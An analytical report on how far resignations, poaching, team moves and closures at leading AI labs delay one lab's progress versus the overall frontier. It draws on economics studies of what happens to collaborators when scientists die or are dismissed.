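# How much disrupting leading research teams slows frontier AI progress

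## What disrupting a research team means and how a delay is measured

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The frontier is the most capable set of models that any developer has at a given time. If a lab at or near the frontier loses leading researchers, has a team quit together, or closes, its own work may slow. AI progress as a whole may slow much less, because the other labs carry on and the people who left often join one of them. The size of the delay therefore depends on whether one measures the lab's progress or the frontier's, since the same event can set one lab back by months and barely delay the frontier.

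In this report, disruption means resignations, hiring by rivals, dismissals, closures, mergers and moves. The report does not cover violence or sabotage, or assess any living person as a point of failure.

### How a frontier model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of these examples, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. This stage needs less compute (computing power) but a lot of labour, although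 artificially generated data is reducing the labour. Since the start of 2025, post-training and extra compute at the time of use have become larger sources of improvement. The growing role of post-training does not necessarily make leading researchers more important, because much of the labour is labelling data and writing examples, which they mostly do not do.

Research teams do most of their work before the big training run. Someone proposes a change to the model's design or data mix, the lab tries it at small scale, and the ideas that survive go into larger tests. These trials, often called "derisking runs" according to the research group Epoch AI, use most of the computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research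 and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the stock market. The rest went on experiments, generated data and models that the companies never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure dollars rather than calculations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Budgets have grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026, for all purposes, at about $50 billion.

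Researchers choose which ideas to test and interpret the results. Experiment compute, the part of a lab's computing power used to test ideas rather than serve users, determines how many experiments they can run and how large those experiments can be. The model learns from data. When researchers leave, the lab loses some judgement but keeps its chips and data. The remaining staff can run as many experiments as before, though they may choose worse ones. They still know which earlier ideas worked, so they don't have to start over. Denain and Wu make a related point about competitors, who can skip much of the exploration if they learn what worked at the frontier.

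### Five kinds of disruption

The mildest case, at least by headcount, is the loss of one senior person. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported two such losses at Google within a week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. A month later, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quoted LinkedIn counts of 10,219 staff for Google and its DeepMind lab, so two people are about 0.02% of the total. Headcount is a poor guide to influence on research, and this count includes many people who do no research, but it gives an idea of how many people remain to take over the work.

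A lab can also lose many people to rivals one by one over a few months. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* gives the example of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that lost four of its co-founders within a year. Losing this many people interrupts projects and unsettles those who stay, so more may leave. It also breaks up working relationships that took years to form.

In an intact move, most of a team changes employer or location together. The old lab loses nearly everything the team knew how to do, but the field loses little more than the time the team takes to move and set up again, if the new employer has enough compute.

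When a lab closes, its staff may go to different employers or leave the field, but they may also stay together. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that after corporate bankruptcies, inventors who had worked together were likely to move jointly to a new firm, which limited the loss. What happens to a closed lab's code and records depends on whether anyone buys them.

The remaining kind of disruption is the loss of staff by several labs at once, for instance because a new company recruits from all of them or because researchers quit frontier work altogether. The rivals that would otherwise make up for a lab's losses have then lost people too. The effect depends heavily on where the researchers go. Their skills are still in use if they all join one new lab, but no competitor gains those skills if they leave the industry. AFP's *'They're playing with our lives': AI researcher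 quits Anthropic* (2026) reports one such exit, by a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though a single exit is far from a general one.

A legal limit on research differs from all of these. A law can bind every lab in a country at once, so that no domestic rival can take over the work, and it leaves the teams and their know-how in place for when the limit ends. Some people in the industry have asked for roughly this. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and they urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. When one lab slows down alone, whether by choice or because it has lost staff, its competitors keep going.

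A cut in compute also differs because know-how spreads between labs and chips do not. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists several ways it spreads: researchers change jobs, gossip, reconstruct a rival's method from public hints, and train their own models on a stronger model's output. All of these could help a lab replace what its former staff knew. Epoch AI doubts that they can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute, though it calls its evidence limited and thinks that training on a rival's output may shrink such a gap several-fold. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which takes three months in Epoch AI's illustration. This evidence is indirect, since it compares richer and poorer labs rather than one lab before and after a cut, but it gives a reason to expect that lost compute is harder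 to replace than lost knowledge.

### Lab delay and frontier delay

Lab delay is how much later one lab reaches a given capability because of a disruption. Frontier delay is how much later *any* lab reaches it. Both are measured against the date the capability would have been reached without the disruption, and nobody can observe that date.

Suppose a lab is twelve months away from some capability when several people leave. It works at half speed for six months, then returns to normal. In those six months it does three months' worth of work, which leaves nine months' worth, so it reaches the capability in month 15 instead of month 12. The lab delay is three months, which is the length of the slowdown times the share of speed lost (6 × 0.5 = 3).

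The lab loses those three months once. Five years later it is still three months behind where it would have been, and no further. (The half speed here is the speed of the lab's progress. Losing half the staff need not have that effect, and losing a few people might.)

If a disruption slows a lab permanently rather than temporarily, the delay keeps growing. A lab that works 5% more slowly is less than three weeks behind after a year, which hardly anyone outside would notice, but three months behind after five years and six months behind after ten. A figure for the delay from a lasting slowdown therefore means little unless it comes with a date or a capability. A study that follows a team for only one year cannot distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent loss.

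Now suppose that a rival that has lost nobody was on track to reach the same capability in month 13. If the rival keeps its pace, the frontier delay is one month, because it can't exceed the lead (the number of months by which the most advanced lab is ahead of the next one). If the people who left have joined the rival and sped it up, the frontier delay may be shorter. It could even be negative, meaning that the capability arrives earlier than it would have without the disruption.

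### What leaves with people and what stays

Codified knowledge is knowledge held in papers, code, data, logs or model weights, so it remains when people leave. A lab that lost everyone who built its latest model would still have the model, and could keep serving it to users and training it further. It would also have the records of past experiments, including the failures, which outsiders rarely see. But those records are useful only to people who can understand them, and labs under pressure do not always keep good records.

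Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. An experienced researcher may recognise that a particular wobble in a training run is harmless, or suspect that a promising small-scale result will disappear at larger scale, without being able to give a rule for either. A departing colleague can spend a fortnight writing down unrecorded steps, but a skill that is hard to describe takes longer to pass on, usually by working side by side. If the only person with that skill has already left, the others have to relearn it by trial and error. The lab loses whatever knowledge a departing researcher has not passed on, but the field may keep it, because the researcher may continue working elsewhere.

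Team-specific capital is the extra productivity that people have with particular colleagues and lose when they part. The term comes from *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018), which distinguishes it from general skill, which is useful at any firm, and firm-specific skill, which helps a person work with anyone at the same firm. In the paper's data on American inventors, this capital appeared to come more from people learning to work together on joint projects than from a good initial match. If that holds for AI labs, a long-standing team has more to lose than a new one of equal talent. Dispersing a team destroys this capital even if every member immediately finds another research job, whereas moving the team intact keeps most of it.

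### How to measure the effect of losing people

Nobody can remove researchers from some labs at random and leave others alone, which would be the cleanest way to measure the effect of a departure. In such situations, social scientists use natural experiments, events outside their control that let them measure an effect almost as they would in a trial. Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* describes the approach as relying on naturally occurring differences between groups that do and do not experience some condition.

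A common way to analyse them is difference-in-differences, which in its basic form, as Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, note, involves two groups and two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who lost a colleague went from ten papers a year to seven. A before-and-after comparison would put the cost at three papers. But similar researchers who lost nobody went from ten to nine over the same years, so one of the three would probably have gone missing anyway:

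effect = (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 papers a year

The subtraction gives the right answer only if, without the loss, the average output of both groups would have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends. The groups can start at different levels. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what the first group would have done if the colleague had stayed.

Jaravel and colleagues show how much the estimated effect of losing a collaborator depends on the comparison group. They identified 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and the same number of patent applications by the year of the death. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the dead with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched inventors. Using all of the other 750,000 or so inventors would have been misleading, because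 someone with many co-inventors is more likely to lose one. The bereaved co-inventors averaged about 12 patent applications, against 2.3 in the full population, and their careers were probably already on a different path. The matched groups had followed similar paths before the death and diverged only afterwards. Eight years after the death, the bereaved group's citation-weighted patents were 15% lower than they would otherwise have been. Converting this fall in individual collaborators' output into months of delay for a lab, let alone a field, takes further assumptions.

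Early deaths suit this method because their timing hardly ever depends on anyone's research plans, whereas people choose when to resign. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) derives the exact conditions under which the method still works when people choose for themselves. Whatever drives the choice must be unrelated, on average, to how the outcome would have changed without it. If no motive can be ruled out, the method works only when outcomes change over time by the same amount for everyone, which would not be true of any research lab. The paper also re-examines an American job-training programme for which a randomised trial supplied a benchmark. The simple version of difference-in-differences was badly off, and adjusting for the participants' characteristics reduced the error.

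Some AI researchers time their exits. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off his departure until the company had launched its new models and its assistant, Muse. If a lab is usually quieter in the months after a launch, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the lull to the departure. The same error arises when people leave because they see that a project is failing. Planned exits can also understate the effect of sudden ones, because someone who waits for a convenient moment and hands over properly does less damage than someone who leaves abruptly halfway through a training run.

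Studying deaths avoids most of these problems, but a scientist who dies cannot go on to work for a competitor. These studies therefore measure what happens when knowledge leaves the field altogether, and they probably overstate what the field loses when a researcher moves from one AI lab to another.

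## Three views of what sets the pace of AI progress

How much a departure slows AI progress depends on what was setting the pace beforehand, which people in the field disagree about. The key-people view is that a few exceptional researchers set it, along with leaders determined to build very capable AI. The compute view is that chips and the money to buy them set it, and that ideas turn up once the hardware is good enough. The mobility view is that researchers matter, but those who leave a lab usually carry on working elsewhere, so another lab gains what the first one loses. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has given good arguments for more than one of them.

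### The case for key people

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, offers a number in support of the key-people view. An accomplished AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. This is one unnamed person's guess, reported secondhand, and the investor adds that the number has since grown. It is also unclear whether each of the 100 could direct the whole job or knew only one essential part. In the first case, a lab that lost one of them could look for another. In the second, a single resignation might delay the work until somebody relearned that part.

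The essay's main argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Thousands of people could fill most of the jobs at an ordinary software company, but work at an AI lab is closer to science. Staff run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, of a kind nobody has run before, and they may need doctoral training, which takes years. A lab therefore can't replace them quickly, and the investor calls the risk of losing them potentially fatal. The essay also concedes that company leaders control the budgets, and that when people resign in protest, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

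The pay offered to top researchers seems to support this view. When Meta set up a new lab in the summer of 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers above $100 million for the first year and up to $300 million over four years. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, put the typical offer at $200 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the $300 million reports false. In TechRepublic's *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that figures of $100–200 million were not accurate by themselves. But he also said it made sense to do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers. By June 2026, he thought a dozen or a couple of dozen people would be enough for a major advance, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive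 major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026).

High pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because an employer who believed that compute sets the pace could make the same offers. Seventy researchers at $50 million a year each would cost $3.5 billion a year. If their employer spends $100 billion a year on data centres, the researchers would cover their pay by making that compute 3.5% more useful. Zuckerberg has made much the same argument, according to The Information, calling researchers' pay "quite small compared to the overall investment". Pay also reflects rivalry, since a researcher who helps Meta overtake a competitor is worth a lot to Meta even if the move doesn't speed up the frontier.

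Meta's position before the hiring spree is better evidence. SemiAnalysis observed that Meta had been falling behind the leading labs despite seemingly unlimited resources, and had lost its lead in open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Money alone was evidently not enough, but SemiAnalysis blamed a shortage of compute as well as talent, so Meta isn't a clean test of either view.

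More recently, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported for Axios that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also said that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An investor in OpenAI said that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This influence has limits. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Influence over a company's lobbying is also not the same as influence over its technical progress. Still, executives would be unlikely to give way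 to people they could easily replace, so their behaviour suggests that they expect departures to harm their own company. It is only weak evidence of how much departures would slow the field.

Sutskever made the technical case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the industry had "more companies than ideas by quite a bit" because scaling up had led everyone to do the same thing. He also said that some of the great advances had needed little compute, which suggests that a lack of compute had not held them back. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on two graphics processors (GPUs). No single experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs of that time.

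Patel objected that the transformer became famous only because people later tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a lab with 50 ideas and modest compute would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history and accepted that compute becomes a big differentiator among labs that follow the same approach, but he thought a lab trying something different needs less of it.

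Sutskever's account of research taste suggests why it might matter which researchers a lab loses. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and the two failures can look alike. Somebody has to decide whether to keep debugging or give up, and Sutskever says he relies on a prior belief about how AI ought to work. If only a few people have reliable beliefs of this kind, a lab that loses them may abandon good ideas and use months of compute on bad ones.

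### Labs led by believers

In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, one participant extended the key-people view from researchers to leaders by considering what would happen if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all closed voluntarily. Believers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can do, had founded these labs when most of the field considered the subject disreputable and investors saw little profit in it. The participant thought other companies would keep enlarging language models but, without the same aim, would reach AGI slowly and indirectly, perhaps decades later. The participant described this as a strong view, weakly held.

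Others in the exchange replied that Meta and the start-up Inflection AI were already large players, and that many employees of the closed labs would found new ones. The participant doubted that either Meta or Inflection had a real plan for AGI.

Whatever its merits in 2023, the argument depends on there being no other labs to succeed the original three, and now there are. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SSI all openly pursue AGI or something beyond it, and the full number of such developers is probably higher, since this list leaves out every Chinese lab. Meta, which the participant had dismissed, now has a group of about 50 people working towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), according to Fortune (2025). If all three original labs closed, at least Meta and SSI would still be pursuing the same goal, although neither makes the most capable models today.

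A 2026 post on the same forum, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, revived the debate in a more modest form. One commenter argued that surprisingly few people really understand what they are building, so a refusal by Anthropic's researchers to work on making models more capable would by itself slow progress meaningfully. Another expected that if a closure left a gap in the market, people who think the danger is a delusion would start a dozen more frontier companies. Neither commenter estimated how many months of delay would result.

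### The case for compute and capital

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is perhaps the best-known holder of the compute view. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, he described his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that only about seven things do. These are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep scaling, and two technical matters that keep the calculation numerically stable. He told Patel that he had seen very little since then that contradicted it. Researchers would still have to choose the data and the training goal and keep the run stable, but the list implies that many competent people could do this work without being geniuses.

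Capital limits how quickly a lab can add compute. In Fortune (2026), Amodei said that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a company must commit the money long before it knows what it will earn. He said that if Anthropic bought compute expecting $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Even a very talented research team can do little to shorten construction or reduce the financial risk.

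Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the compute view its best statistical support. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and split each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts:

log-odds of score = effect of training compute + progress shared by all developers + the developer's own advantage + remainder

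Log-odds rescale percentages so that 50% becomes zero. Ten times as much compute added 0.79, enough to raise a model from 50% to about 69%. The best late model used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as the best early one, which is worth about 2.9 on this scale. Techniques that spread through the whole field added about 0.7, the same as 7.5 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, and that no company is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

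Researchers may contribute more than 10–20%, because the calculation covers only models that labs succeeded in training, and somebody had to make a run with 5,000 times the compute work. Below the frontier, the same data show large differences in efficiency that chips can't explain. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Within a single company, a model near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, partly because the models were built for different purposes. Mertens and colleagues also estimate compute from model size and the amount of training text, so they miss much of the compute that labs now use for post-training.

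The other half of the compute view, that ideas arrive when the hardware permits, rests on the history of invention. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people discover technologies more than they create them, and that earlier discoveries largely determine the order. Its evidence is how often several people make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. *Progression of the Inevitable* adds the electric telegraph, which five people invented, and logarithms, which three did. The sociologist Robert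 K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, called independent multiple discovery the dominant pattern in science and said that single discoveries are the cases that need explaining.

If someone else would soon have made most discoveries anyway, losing the first discoverer delays progress only a little. Barnett and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

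Two years is a short time in the history of technology but a long time in a race whose leaders are months apart. An idea can arrive on schedule by the historical standard and still be a year late because certain researchers left a lab. Lists of simultaneous discoveries are also selective, since they leave out inventions that were feasible for decades before anyone made them. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology and deny only that people can prevent one permanently. Their critics have mostly disputed the claim about permanent prevention. Jan Kulveit objects that it leaves out human agency and the chance that societies will become better at acting together, and Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, maintains that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Resolving this dispute would not settle how long a lab's loss of researchers delays the frontier.

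A reply in the 2023 LessWrong exchange bears more directly on delay. The commenter argued that a frontier model is less like the telephone than like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Such a project needs talented people, billions of dollars, leaders with a clear aim, and the ability to organise it all, in the same place. Several people may have the same idea at once without several organisations being ready to carry it out. This is a good argument, but it is weaker now that there are more than one or two such organisations.

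Sutskever's estimate favours the compute view. In 2023, Patel asked him how much later the deep learning revolution would have come without him, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers. He guessed about a year, and at most a modest number of years, but warned that nobody can rerun history. He reasoned that the work keeps getting easier. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used to demonstrate AlexNet, was huge and very hard to use when it came out, but within a few years anyone could have downloaded it and experimented with it. As chips improve, a given step takes less skill, so more people could take it. This argument applies better to advances that ordinary hardware will soon make easy than to a lab's next model, which uses about the most compute that anyone can assemble.

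### The case for mobility

The mobility view, like the key-people view, starts from the scarcity of talent, but it holds that anyone who leaves one lab will soon be at another, because few people can do the work and every lab wants them. Fortune reported that Meta staffed its new lab with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Euronews (2026) described how Thinking Machines Lab had gathered engineers who had worked on ChatGPT, Character.ai, Mistral's models and PyTorch (a widely used set of tools for building AI), and how Meta then tried to recruit from Thinking Machines. Others leave to start companies, as the founders of Anthropic and SSI did. Brookings traces this tradition to 1957, when eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor to found Fairchild Semiconductor, which went on to lay the foundation for modern computing.

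A researcher's move to another lab can even speed up frontier progress, because someone who has been waiting for chips may get more done at a lab that has plenty. According to TechRepublic, Zuckerberg told interviewers that Meta's compute per researcher was one of the main reasons people joined. People also move the other way, leaving a well-equipped lab for a start-up with less compute.

Ideas also spread between companies without researchers moving. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that in the past, when one company produced an advance, its rivals scrambled and produced something similar after a while. He expects this to continue even with a very different kind of AI. Releasing such a system would show competitors that it was possible, though not how to build it, and they would start trying to work that out.

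Researchers who change labs still lose some productive time. Patel suggested in the same interview that a new hire at SSI probably becomes a net benefit within six months. If ten people change labs and each contributes nothing for six months, the field loses five years of one researcher's work. That loss matters to a start-up but would have little effect on a large lab.

The main objection is that people who leave may not find each other, or an employer that can use them. One participant in the 2023 exchange argued that if several big labs closed at once, hundreds of unemployed researchers would approach investors together, just when the closures had made investors nervous. Many would be good at research but bad at running a company. They would probably end up scattered across small firms that together made slower progress than the old labs had. Another participant disagreed, arguing that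 innovation in oil drilling had followed the break-up of Standard Oil, that much worse-run companies had raised billions, and that scientists could always hire someone to negotiate for them.

Events since then have partly eased the worry about money. SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025 while it was still focused on research and had no settled plan for making money. But SSI had a famous founder and raised its money during a boom, so its success is weak evidence that hundreds of people could find funding after a collapse. Even $3 billion is modest beside the $5–6 billion a year that a company like OpenAI was spending on experiments alone, according to public estimates Patel cited. The researchers would also have to find each other, and Euronews noted that few executives can attract top researchers in large numbers. If that is right, how much scattering a team slows progress depends on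 whether one of those few executives brings it back together, so the mobility view also depends on key people.

### What each view implies

People who hold these views rarely say what they would expect from a particular event, but their arguments imply fairly definite answers.

| Disruption | Key people set the pace | Compute sets the pace | Researchers matter but move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One senior person leaves | Long lab delay if that person chose the research direction; some frontier delay if the lab was leading | Almost none | Short lab delay; frontier delay near zero |
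| Many people leave for rivals, one by one | Long lab delay; frontier delay until a strong core team forms again | Short lab delay while the lab hires | Long lab delay; rivals gain much of what the lab loses |
| A team moves together | The lead goes with the team | The lead stays with the chips | Long lab delay; the frontier loses only the time needed to set up again |
| A lab closes | Frontier delay of a year or more if few labs have comparable people | Short frontier delay if rivals take over its chips | Months if staff regroup; longer if they scatter |
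| People leave several labs and quit the field | The longest frontier delay of all | Short frontier delay, as newcomers fill the posts | Long frontier delay, because no lab gains what the others lose |

Both the key-people view and the mobility view imply that a lab will slow down after losing a team, so a slowdown there does little to help us choose between them. What happens at the team's new lab is more informative. If that lab has fewer chips and still takes the lead, that would be strong evidence against the compute view. The compute and mobility views are hard to tell apart at the frontier as long as people stay in the industry, since both imply that progress there will hardly slow. Their implications differ only if many researchers leave the industry, which has not happened so far. Curi reported that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on "pacing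 the frontier", but signing a petition is a much smaller step than quitting.

### Four points that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about how replaceable individual researchers are, meaning how long the field would wait for someone else to have the same idea or make the same judgement. Sutskever's guess of about a year was for the founders of a whole field, which suggests a shorter wait for most people working now. He also told Patel that he would expect diminishing returns from copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. By the same reasoning, losing one unusual thinker may hurt a lab more than losing several excellent people who think alike.

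Of the three views, the mobility view depends most on whether teams survive a move. Zuckerberg has compared Meta's small elite lab to a boat in which everyone has to pull their weight, and said that one person who doesn't does far more damage there than elsewhere in the company. If research works like that, team-specific capital is large, and counting how many members of a scattered team found new jobs would understate the loss.

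The views also differ on how much of researchers' knowledge is tacit, and so spreads only when they move. Sutskever said in 2023 that labs were publishing less, so that rivals would take longer to rediscover a promising direction. This secrecy makes each person who knows a method more valuable, even if the method would be easy to write down.

The effect of losing researchers also depends on how far compute limits their work. If a lab's staff propose 100 experiments a month but its chips can run only 40, the lab could lose a quarter of its staff, see proposals fall to 75, and still run 40 experiments. It would lose only the departed staff's help in choosing which 40 to run. If its chips could run 90, the same departures would cut its experiments by a sixth, from 90 to 75, on top of any loss of judgement.

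## What happens to research when key scientists die or are dismissed

The best natural experiments on losing researchers come from the life sciences, American patent records and German universities under the Nazis, where researchers died or the government dismissed them. Their collaborators produced less for years. It is less clear whether anyone else produced less, and that question matters more for frontier AI.

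### The coauthors of eminent life scientists

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or academy membership. They identified those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research, then excluded 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. The remaining 112 "superstars" died at 57 on average, with about 140 papers and 47 coauthors each.

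Azoulay and colleagues studied 5,267 coauthors of elite scientists who died, all of them faculty at American medical schools. They matched 5,064 of these coauthors with scientists at a similar career stage, with a similar record, who had written papers with an elite scientist who did not die. They measured output as papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. Excluding papers written with the elite scientist, it fell by 5.3%.

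The loss took three or four years to show up clearly, then kept growing, and the coauthors never recovered. Grief doesn't seem to explain this pattern, since its effects would probably come early and then fade. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while, and that because a typical federal grant lasts three to five years, they may not have felt the loss until they next applied for funding. To check their method, the researchers assigned fictitious bereavement dates to the matched scientists and found no effect.

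Interrupted projects can't explain much of the loss either. The average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, and the last one had come out nine years before the death. The table shows how the fall varied between groups of coauthors, with the regression estimates converted into percentages. A difference is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

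| Group of coauthors | Change in their output | Change for the comparison group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter whose topics were closest to the star's | −17% | −6% (the other three-quarters) | At the 5% level, barely |
| Worked with one of the most cited stars | −11% | −3% (less cited stars) | At the 10% level |
| Worked with one of the best-funded stars | −9% | −7% (less well-funded stars) | No |
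| Wrote ten or more papers with the star | −10% | −7% (one or two papers) | No |
| Worked at the same institution | −5% | −9% (elsewhere) | No |
| Had trained under the star | −3% | −8% (had not) | No |
| Only ever shared the middle of an author list with the star | +1% | −9% (all others) | At the 10% level |

(The text of *Superstar Extinction* gives a fall of 12.2% for the coauthors closest in topic, but this seems to be their extra loss, on top of what the others lost.)

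The people who lost most worked on the same topics as the star, or had worked with a star whose papers others cited heavily. Former trainees, nearby colleagues and the coauthors of well-funded stars did not lose the most, as they should have if stars had mattered because they controlled money and jobs. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They call the case circumstantial, which is fair, since most of the differences are statistically weak and they could not test whether stars had helped their coauthors get papers into good journals. Younger coauthors lost most, and those more than 25 years into their careers had no measurable loss, which fits this conclusion but would also fit other explanations.

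If collaborators suffer because they lose a star scientist's ideas, the damage can extend beyond the star's own organisation. Coauthors in another city lost at least as much as those in the same building. But some personal tie seems necessary, because scientists who had only appeared alongside the star in the middle of an author list lost nothing. Leading AI labs keep many of their methods secret, so most of a researcher's close collaborators probably work at the same lab, which would then bear most of this kind of loss.

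### The fields they left behind

A loss to 47 coauthors slows a whole field only if nobody else takes up the work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what scientists other than the coauthors did after such a loss. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's quip that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

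This time the sample was 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, half of them after a long illness. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, Azoulay and colleagues used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same topic, based on keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated each cluster as a subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year of the death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around living stars of similar age, whose papers had appeared in the same journals in the same years. The paper counts exclude the star's own papers.

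After a death, the star's past collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everybody else published 8.6% more. These two results are compatible because the collaborators were a small minority. They had written about 11% of the papers in the average subfield, so a rough estimate of the total change is:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ −2.3% + 7.7% = +5.4%

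Azoulay and colleagues estimated a rise of 5.2%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The newcomers arrived gradually, and by the fifth year their extra papers made up for the papers the collaborators were no longer publishing.

The 8.2% fall in the earlier study covers everything a coauthor wrote, while the later study's 20.7% fall covers only papers in the dead star's subfield. The larger figure therefore includes papers lost to the subfield because collaborators moved to other subjects, where they may have been just as productive.

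The extra papers were often good. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the scientists who wrote the extra papers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took on its central questions using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away before a star's death because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Few stars could have blocked them directly, since in their last five years only three of the 452 had sat on a panel that awards federal grants and only three had edited a journal. The influx was about 13% for the more highly cited half of the stars and 4% for the rest, which is consistent with this explanation. It was also smaller where the star's collaborators held a large share of the subfield's funding,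 though these comparisons show only correlations.

The newcomers' total output did not rise after the star's death. They wrote more on the star's topic and less on their previous topics, so the subfield recovered at the expense of others. Its recovery therefore does not show that science gains when a leading scientist departs. Something similar could happen inside an AI lab. If the lab loses its best researcher on training methods, it can move people over from data or evaluation. Work on training methods will then recover, but the other work will slow, and the lab will still have one fewer researcher.

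Star scientists probably also deter competitors less in AI than in a small corner of biology. Rival labs already compete openly with the leaders on the same problems, and they don't hold back out of respect for a famous researcher at OpenAI or Google. A departure might still speed progress if the person had kept a lab committed to a failing approach, but the 8.6% figure is a poor guide to how often that happens.

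### When ordinary inventors die

Most people who leave an AI lab are not superstars, so the deaths of ordinary inventors may be a better guide to the typical departure. The 4,714 inventors whose deaths Jaravel and colleagues studied had applied for only 2.5 patents each, on average. Eight years after a death, co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower than they otherwise would have been, and their earnings were 4% lower, or about $7,000 a year. Both losses built up gradually, as in the life sciences. One reason is that an inventor who has just lost a partner may still be filing patents on work they did together.

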